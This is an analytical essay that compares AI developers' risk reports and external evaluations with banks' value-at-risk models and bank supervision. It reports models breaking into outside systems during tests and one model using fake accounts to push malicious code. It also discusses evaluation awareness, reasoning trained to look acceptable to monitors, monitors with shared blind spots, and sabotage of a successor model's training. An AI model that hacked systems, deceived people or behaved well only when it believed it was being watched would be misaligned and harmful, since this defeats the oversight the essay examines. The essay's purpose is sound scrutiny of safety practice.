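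Initial margin is usually calculated with a model much like VaR. US rules require clearing houses to set it high enough to cover at least 99% of price moves, based on past data, over the time needed to close a position. For a swap portfolio with a daily standard deviation of $1 million and a five-day closing period, the margin is $5.2 million if price moves follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation triples, the requirement rises to $15.6 million and the member has to raise another $10.4 million at short notice, probably when other members also need cash. In March 2020, when the pandemic hit markets, clearing houses raised their initial margin requirements by roughly $300 billion in a month.

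## Where measurements of AI risk could fail as value-at-risk did

Clearing houses still set margin with models much like VaR because they need a figure before any loss happens. AI companies similarly have to argue that a model is safe enough before they release it, and the worst harms they worry about have never happened. Their evidence shares several, though not all, of VaR's weaknesses.

### How developers justify a release

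Developers start with capability tests, sets of tasks that measure what a model can do. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks (standard test sets), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

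Developers compare the results with thresholds they set in advance, each describing an ability that would call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's thresholds cover abilities such as automating AI research and helping someone develop new biological or chemical weapons.

A safety case then turns the evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. Anthropic publishes something close to this in its risk reports. The first, a trial run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk that a model's own actions would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the dangers of misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons.

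Anthropic's argument about misalignment has eight claims. Among them are that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misbehaviour it knows about should do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of what remains. Another is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. In the report that presents this argument, Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, though it thought the evidence could still support the lower rating.

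### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model completes 10,000 independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.03%. The developer therefore cannot confidently rule out a failure rate of 0.03%, which would produce about 300 failures in a million uses.

After n clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To lower that limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean trials. A bank could test a 99% VaR much more easily, because it expected two or three exceptions every year.

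The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the developer ran 100 prompts 100 times each, and a prompt that triggers the failure does so nearly every time, the 10,000 trials provide little more information than 100 independent trials. The limit is then 3%. Users will also write prompts that no tester thought of.

Even after a failure has happened, its estimated rate depends on how many transcripts the developer divides by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then searched about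 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The first rate is for security tests that might have had internet access, and the second is for a mixture that includes much other work. Neither would predict the rate in a new setting. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. A tester without that misconfiguration could have run millions of trials and seen no incidents.

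Danielsson and de Vries estimated rare losses by extrapolating from less rare ones. An AI developer could likewise use the frequency of minor misbehaviour to estimate that of serious misbehaviour, but this works only if the serious kind is a larger version of the minor. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, minor incidents in one generation of models would be a poor guide to the next.

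### Ceilings and floors

Most benchmarks don't measure how reliably a model succeeds, just as VaR omits the size of the worst losses. They report the model's average success on a single try, or whether it solved a problem at least once in several tries.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy falls when models must be right consistently. It used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

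The gap was far larger for weaker models. Among twelve representative models, the ceiling (solving a group at least once) ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, which made the models look nearly identical, while the floor (consistent success) ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the figures do not estimate failure rates in ordinary use. But a small error rate matters more in tasks with many steps. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, completes ten steps without a mistake only 74% of the time.

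A risk report needs both the ceiling and the floor. The ceiling is the right measure when the worry is that a model could help someone build a weapon, since one success in four tries is bad enough. A developer that relies on the model to refuse such requests, or to monitor other models, needs to know the floor. The ceiling is also hard to find. In its June tests, METR could not establish an upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities because METR's hardest tasks were not hard enough. It still judged, partly from other evidence, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

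### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a single measure that competing developers could share. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should track perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage:

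perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word (or piece of a word) in the text, given the words before it, and N is the number of words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Lower is better. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

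Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) and on a Chinese news site in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026).

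| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Reference point | 127 |
| o1 | About the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit based on training loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Standard deviation similarly misranked Danielsson's two hypothetical assets by risk.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

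The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The 1988 capital accord had a similar side effect, steering banks towards weak borrowers.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much AI progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among models whose developers publish the parameters, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

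Pachocki had already named some of these problems, including advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies. Larsen and colleagues added that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, so a company that broke the agreement could catch up quickly. They still favoured a limit as a first standard that others could improve, and considered it harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case.

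The proposal is more like a crude capital ratio than like VaR. An outsider can check it without accepting the company's view of its own risk, but it encourages companies to shift their effort to whatever the ratio leaves out. Kaplan wants to add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how far AI is speeding up AI research. These come closer to the actual danger, but they require more judgement from the companies the limits would bind.

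### When testing changes the behaviour

Danielsson's version of Goodhart's law concerned traders who react to a risk estimate. With AI, the measurement can also change the model directly, through training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this text for signs of misbehaviour. If training rewards reasoning that graders like, the text can become more acceptable without the behaviour improving. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, draws attention to how much Anthropic's training had exposed this reasoning to grading.

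A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Value-at-risk did not have this problem, because the past prices a bank used did not depend on whether a risk manager was looking. If a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and behaves well in all of those, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.1% of trials. That is a tenth of the real rate, and a million more trials of the same kind would only make the testers more confident in the wrong estimate.

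Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It was the main point of disagreement when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

A dispute in October concerned the same problem. During a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better, but disagreed about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of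 being evaluated. More good results in the same tests would not settle this, since both explanations predict them.

A real setting can also be mistaken for a simulation. In the four break-ins, the instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access. If testers are wrong about the connection, a model's actions in a supposed simulation can cause real harm.

### Calm data and shared blind spots

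UBS estimated the risk of its mortgage securities from five good years. AI developers have no bad years to use, at least for the catastrophes their reports consider. In its review of the February report, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. That experience is good evidence against common, visible failures, but much weaker evidence against a failure that would need a rare opportunity or a more capable model.

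Anthropic gives four arguments for its claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. They draw on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Based on each argument alone, Anthropic rates such misalignment "unlikely" in two cases and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. Combining them to reach "very unlikely" makes sense if each adds something the others lack.

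The estimated risk can depend heavily on whether the arguments for a model's safety are independent. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% chance of hidden misalignment, and each of four arguments provides evidence that is five times as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If the arguments are independent, their combined evidence is 5⁴, or 625, times as likely, and the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.02%. If all four would fail for the same reason, for example because misaligned models tend to pass the company's tests, they count for little more than one argument, and the chance is about 2%, roughly 120 times as high. LTCM similarly overestimated the independence of its trades, which seemed nearly unrelated until August 1998.

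The same applies to safeguards. Two monitors that each miss one dangerous action in 100 will both miss one in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but one in 100 if they have the same blind spot.

### METR's review of the August report

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

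A bank supervisor might similarly conclude that a bank is safe for now mainly because its positions are small, and that its risk model might not raise an alarm if they grew. METR's doubt is like Manganelli's about the supervisors' backtest, since a "low" result gives little information if the method would return it whether the risk was low or moderate.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had also asked Claude to review the argument, but Claude is hardly an independent reviewer.

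If limited capabilities are the main reason for confidence, they need to be measured well. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research beyond human control. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. The new thresholds are not necessarily looser, but they make successive reports harder to compare, as JPMorgan's new VaR model did in 2012.

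The reviews also arrived late. They covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and by the time METR published the reviews it had already evaluated two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 on five tasks and stated that it was not checking compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or assessing the model's alignment. VaR lagged because it averaged old prices. Risk reports also lag, because people take months to write and check them and the models change in that time.

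### Where the comparison breaks down

The evidence behind a bank's VaR differs from the evidence behind a risk report in several ways, some of which favour the AI developer.

| | Bank with a VaR model | AI developer with a risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes to check against | About 250 trading days a year | Many minor failures, no catastrophes |
| Controlled experiments | Cannot rerun a market crash | Can repeat a test and change one condition |
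| Deliberate faults | Can only imagine them in a stress test | Can train a faulty model and see whether its methods catch it |
| Form of the result | One sum of money | Many test results, an argument and a rating in words |
| Protection if the estimate is wrong | Capital of at least three times average VaR | Safeguards, monitoring and early thresholds |

The developer's biggest advantage is that it can run experiments. Nobody could replay October 1987 without portfolio insurance, so Jorion and Daníelsson were still arguing about the crash 15 years later. A developer can compare how a model does on the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. It can also train a model to misbehave and check whether its auditors notice, which is the nearest thing to a backtest for a detection method. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

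Developers also base their case on more than one figure. A reader of the August report can reject one claim and see how much of the argument still holds, which was impossible with a VaR of $100 million. But 212 benchmark scores that rise and fall together provide less information than 212 independent scores would. A busy director may also remember only the word "low", as some bank directors remembered only the VaR.

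Banks could pay for their mistakes, up to a point. Under the Basel rules, the multiplier of three left a margin for error, and too many exceptions normally raised the multiplier. An AI developer has no equivalent fund to cover a catastrophe and faces no automatic penalty for a bad estimate. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's latest policy dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. That promise had been the closest thing Anthropic had to the Basel penalty. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

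### Putting numbers on AI risk

Some researchers think the remedy is more quantification. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, and that developers often measure capability without going on to estimate risk. They want developers to set out each path from a hazard to a harm, then estimate how likely each step is and how bad the harm would be.

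Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of a certain kind each year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If a new model raised the success rate to 4% and the number of attempts to 1,500, the expected damage would rise to $300 million. A score on a hacking test might help estimate the 4%, but it gives no information about the 1,500. Touzet and colleagues object that most published work neglects the dependence between steps. In this example, the same improvement in the model might raise both the number of attempts and the success rate.

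They do not regard a safety case as a substitute for the estimates, because it is an argument that a system is safe and does not estimate how likely or severe each harm is. They would use the estimates as evidence within safety cases. An outsider can also dispute the figure of 1,500 more easily than a phrase like "somewhat unlikely".

Touzet and colleagues themselves cite sparse data, heavy tails and rapid change as reasons for caution, and all three also hurt VaR. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found no stable scientific consensus to build on, and warned that some emerging safety practices may undermine established methods of risk management. An estimate based largely on expert opinion could be wrong by a factor of 100 and still look as precise as one based on a thousand days of prices.

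Touzet and colleagues describe one possible arrangement that is close to the Basel Committee's 1996 rule. Developers would model their own risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. They cite finance as an industry in which risk modelling has reduced risk, which was true at some banks but not at UBS.

The record of VaR suggests a narrower use for estimates of AI risk. They could help a developer compare two safeguards or find the assumption that matters most, much as Goldman treated losses above its VaR as a reason to investigate. They would be much weaker as proof that a model is safe enough to release, because the developer would then benefit from a low figure and nobody would have the outcomes needed to correct it. Regulators who did use them for that should at least ask for a range and check how much it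 changes when the arguments or safeguards fail together.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probabilities with firm limits that do not depend on an estimate. A ceiling on the face value of UBS's holdings would have been such a limit. Firm limits are harder to write for AI because developers cannot yet derive a model's behaviour from its design. Touzet and colleagues therefore want research into systems whose safety developers could prove. A cap on perplexity is attractive partly because it is one of the few firm limits that companies could apply now.

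## Who checks AI developers' risk claims: a comparison with 1998

A firm limit on AI development needs someone with the authority to set it and enough information to enforce it. In 1998 the CFTC claimed authority over OTC derivatives but knew little about dealers' positions, while the Federal Reserve could examine the largest dealers but opposed new rules. AI developers hold nearly all the information about their models, and American politicians are still arguing over whether Congress or the states should regulate the developers.

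| | OTC derivatives, 1998 | Advanced AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the information | Dealers, and bank examiners where the dealer was a bank | Developers, and outside evaluators they have let in |
| Whose jurisdiction is in dispute | The CFTC's, which the Treasury, Federal Reserve and SEC denied | The states', which the White House and some in Congress want to override |
| Legal certainty | Courts might void swaps as illegal futures | Companies might face 50 sets of rules |
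| Expertise | Professional traders can judge each other | Lawmakers cannot keep up with the technology |
| Competition from abroad | Trading would move to London | China would take the lead |
| Delay by statute | Five-month freeze, then exclusion in 2000 | Ten-year pause defeated, three-year version drafted |

### Attempts to freeze state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Its sponsors used the same tactic as the supporters of the 1998 freeze on swap rules, putting a contested clause into a huge bill that members had other reasons to support. But this time senators voted on the clause separately, and on 1 July they removed it by 99 to 1.

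The opponents were also much stronger than Brooksley Born had been. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected to losing their powers, whereas Born led one small agency against three larger ones. The industry was split, while in 1998 the dealers' associations had supported the Treasury. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the pause, but other technology companies and investors wanted it.

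Supporters of the pause tried again within months. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the main decision remained with Congress and the courts.

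In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the largest developers would be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A Senate draft in September went further and would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

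These drafts offered more in return than the 1998 freeze, which came with little beyond a study. Twice-yearly audits might have checked developers more closely than the state laws they would have replaced. But like the freeze, the drafts risked turning a temporary pause into one that was permanent in effect.

Neither draft had become law by early December. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus in September and that the president still opposed regulation. The November elections brought in members more in favor of strict rules. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that their bills would have to survive a veto, and hoped this would lead to lighter bills. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected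 the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard had become possible.

### How good are the arguments this time?

The legal certainty argument is weaker for AI than it was for swaps. A dealer in 1998 could lose a whole contract if a court called it a future. A developer that faces several state laws has higher costs, but its contracts remain valid. The two main state laws on advanced AI are also similar, because New York amended its version to follow California's. Uniformity matters more for the many state laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, because a small company may have to comply with dozens of them.

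The argument about foreign competition has changed since 1998, when a bank with offices in New York and London could book the same swap in either city. An AI developer cannot escape the European Union's rules by moving, because they cover any model it offers in the EU. The worry about China is that regulation will make American companies lose time to Chinese competitors. That is a serious objection to a rule that stops a model's release, but hardly a serious one to a rule that requires a report, which a company can write while its work continues.

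Lack of expertise is a bigger problem for governments overseeing AI than it was for those overseeing derivatives in 1998. The Federal Reserve employed people who understood swaps, even though it did not want to regulate them, whereas much of what is known about the most capable AI models comes from the companies that train them. Governments therefore have reason to get access and hire specialists, but this gap does not show that developers can judge their own risks impartially.

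### Laws that passed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also summarize for the state how they assess the risks of using their models internally. The law requires no outside audit, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

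New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. It creates an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. That department took over from the state insurance department, which advised in 2000 that some credit default swaps were not insurance.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, more than a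 thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

However, the AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company might therefore argue that the Commission has no authority over an unreleased model, even one that hundreds of the company's staff use. California's law covers some of these models, but mainly by requiring summaries from the developer.

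### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also interfere with the training of its successor long before either is released. The danger also depends on the developer's monitoring, which a tester who sees only the model cannot judge.

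In September 2026 Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. The company said it could not publish all the material relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so evaluators would see the material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's six staff have similar access to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that the company has compared the six to resident bank examiners.

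OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail:

| | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company |
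| Duration | Permanent | Ongoing | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |
| What they can see | Any of the bank's records | Much of what the company's own risk teams see | A handful of models and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Can they publish? | No, findings are confidential | Yes, apart from redactions | Yes, apart from redactions and results on internal-only models |
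| Can they order changes? | Their agency can | No | No |

A bank examiner's agency can force a bank to act but must normally keep its findings secret, while an AI evaluator can publish its findings but cannot force the company to act.

The right to publish has proved useful but limited. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote the review that METR published on 20 October under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole text, though it removed nothing. The new terms let Anthropic redact only certain categories of information, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed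 the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, which a bank's investors never did, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

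According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's staff can publish what an OpenAI employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't establish it from the logs, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, but not what the statement was. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but the engineer's remark may be the only sign that the logs are incomplete.

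Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee may act on them. But for the models Apollo thinks most need outside scrutiny, the arrangement is as secret as a bank examination and has no legal force.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is not independent by the standard an accountant must meet. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they do not make its work useless. In a stress test published in October, METR and a researcher from Redwood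 Research found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since begun monitoring the runs of its most capable models.

### What examiners saw at Citigroup

Resident examiners had far more authority than METR has, but they did not stop large banks from taking ruinous risks. At Citigroup, the OCC had examiners working inside the main bank, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had a team assigned to the whole group.

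The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the OCC reviewed Citigroup's CDO business in 2005 and told the bank that the business had grown far faster than its controls. In the same year the Federal Reserve barred the group from major acquisitions until it fixed its compliance problems, and lifted the ban in 2006. Citigroup kept building up CDOs. By the autumn of 2007 it had about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, $43 billion of it in the super-senior layers that also caused heavy losses at UBS. Robert Rubin, who had opposed the CFTC in 1998 and was by then a senior figure at Citigroup, told the commission that he had not known of these positions until that autumn.

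Staffing and supervisors' attitudes were part of the explanation. In 2005 examiners from other Federal Reserve banks reviewed the New York team and found that it had too few people to supervise Citigroup continuously. A 2009 review for the New York Fed, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that supervisors deferred too much to banks and were slow to act because they sought consensus first.

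Examiners at another bank, Washington Mutual, recorded far more problems but were no more effective. The Office of Thrift Supervision identified over 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008, according to US Senate investigators, but relied on the bank's promises to fix them. The bank failed in September 2008.

The main problem was therefore weak enforcement rather than lack of access. At Citigroup, examiners found a weakness two years before the losses, and the agencies had the legal power to demand a remedy but did not use it forcefully while profits were high. An AI evaluator who relies on the company's goodwill has even more reason to be tactful. Investors might have asked harder questions about Citigroup if they could have read the OCC's 2005 letter, so AI evaluators should not trade the right to publish for wider access.

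### The risk of fixing the wrong measure

Governments can also act too early. The Basel Committee wrote VaR into its capital rules in 1996 and did not finalise a replacement until 2019. An AI law that relied on today's tests could last as long, even if the tests became obsolete within a year.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument in September 2024 when he vetoed an earlier, stricter bill. The bill covered only models that were very expensive to train, and Newsom thought this could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

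The laws that did pass still use the amount of computation as a threshold. California's covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Computation is a crude measure, like the old capital ratios, but these laws use it only to decide who must report or assess risks, not to certify that anyone is safe. California's law also requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year.

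California lets each developer write its own safety plan. This avoids writing a bad measure into law, but the drawback is that each company chooses how its own risk is measured, as the 1996 rule partly allowed banks to do with their models.

Opponents of regulation can also point out that in 1998 the remedies were already known. Futures exchanges had used clearing houses and margin for decades, so Congress could adapt both for swaps in 2010. Nobody has a comparable remedy for a misaligned model, and even testing methods are unsettled. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, and that a weaker model with better surrounding software can outperform a stronger one.

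This objection is strong against a law that defines how safe a model must be, but much weaker against laws that require developers to report incidents, admit evaluators and protect employees who speak to them, since regulators would need that information to work out a remedy. A legal right of access would also answer Gyges's complaint that a company can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Anthropic has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for its own proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
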